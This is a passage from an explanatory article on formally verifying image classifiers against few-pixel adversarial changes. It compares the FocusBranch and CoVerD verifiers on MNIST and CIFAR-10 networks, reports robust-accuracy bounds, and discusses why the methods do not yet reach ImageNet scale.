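Training against L0 changes made some of these networks easier to verify. Five of the six fully connected networks had been trained this way. On the sixth, which had not, FocusBranch verified 69.1% of the candidate cases and the older verifier verified 13.2%.

On the convolutional networks, most of FocusBranch's improvement over the older verifier comes from testing many cases in parallel. Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and ran both verifiers on one graphics processor, with budgets of five and six pixels, or three pixels for two larger or harder convolutional networks. FocusBranch verified 292 cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the older verifier, but on the convolutional networks it verified 140, compared with the older verifier's 155.

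### Where attacks and proofs almost meet

The counts in Deng and colleagues' paper also give upper and lower limits on robust accuracy for the same networks. The table combines results for the six fully connected networks, each tested on 100 MNIST digits. The first column of percentages gives the upper limit, and the other two give lower limits.

| Budget | No known adversarial example | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with the hull bound |
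|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 4 pixels | 81.8% | 81.2% | 73.5% |
| 5 pixels | 70.2% | 61.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 pixels | 60.0% | 33.3% | 11.7% |

At three pixels, the upper and lower limits coincide, so the robust accuracy is known exactly. At five pixels, the older verifier leaves a gap of about 40 percentage points between them. FocusBranch reduces the gap to 9 points using the same list of adversarial examples, so at least 31 of the 40 points came from the older verifier running out of time, not from missed adversarial examples.

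The remaining 9 points are 54 digits on which FocusBranch ran out of time. Each of these digits either is robust or has an adversarial example that nobody has found. The robust accuracy estimated from known adversarial examples is therefore at most 9 points too high for these networks at five pixels, and it is exact at three pixels.

This doesn't measure σ-zero's own error, because the list of vulnerable images also includes those on which a verifier found an adversarial example, and the published counts don't show how many of these σ-zero had missed. Comparing σ-zero's result with the exact answer for each image would measure that error, at least for small networks and budgets. MNIST suits this test because each pixel has only one value, so counting features, as σ-zero does, is the same as counting pixels.

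Missed adversarial examples also make a verifier look worse than it is. No verifier can prove that a vulnerable image is robust, so each vulnerable image left among the candidates counts as a failure. If a better attack broke 20 of the 54 unresolved digits, FocusBranch's success rate at five pixels would rise from 87.2% to 91.5% without any change to the verifier.

### The distance to ImageNet

The fully connected networks in these tests have between 384 and 1,536 neurons, and most of the convolutional ones have about 4,000. The largest has 34,688. Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten digits at three pixels, with an hour for each digit, and verified eight of nine candidate cases. They also tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten pictures at three pixels and verified four of five candidate cases.

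A standard ImageNet ResNet produces about 800,000 values in its first layer alone, 23 times the number of neurons in the largest network FocusBranch has handled. The images are also a problem, because a 224 by 224 photograph has about 2.6 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an MNIST digit, and attacks on ImageNet often use budgets of 50 pixels or more.

Randomised ablation does work on ImageNet because it needs only the network's outputs, but its certificates don't apply to an ordinary network that takes the whole image as input. Neither approach provides a lower bound on robust accuracy at the budgets tested for the ImageNet networks that σ-zero, Sparse-RS and GRS attacked.
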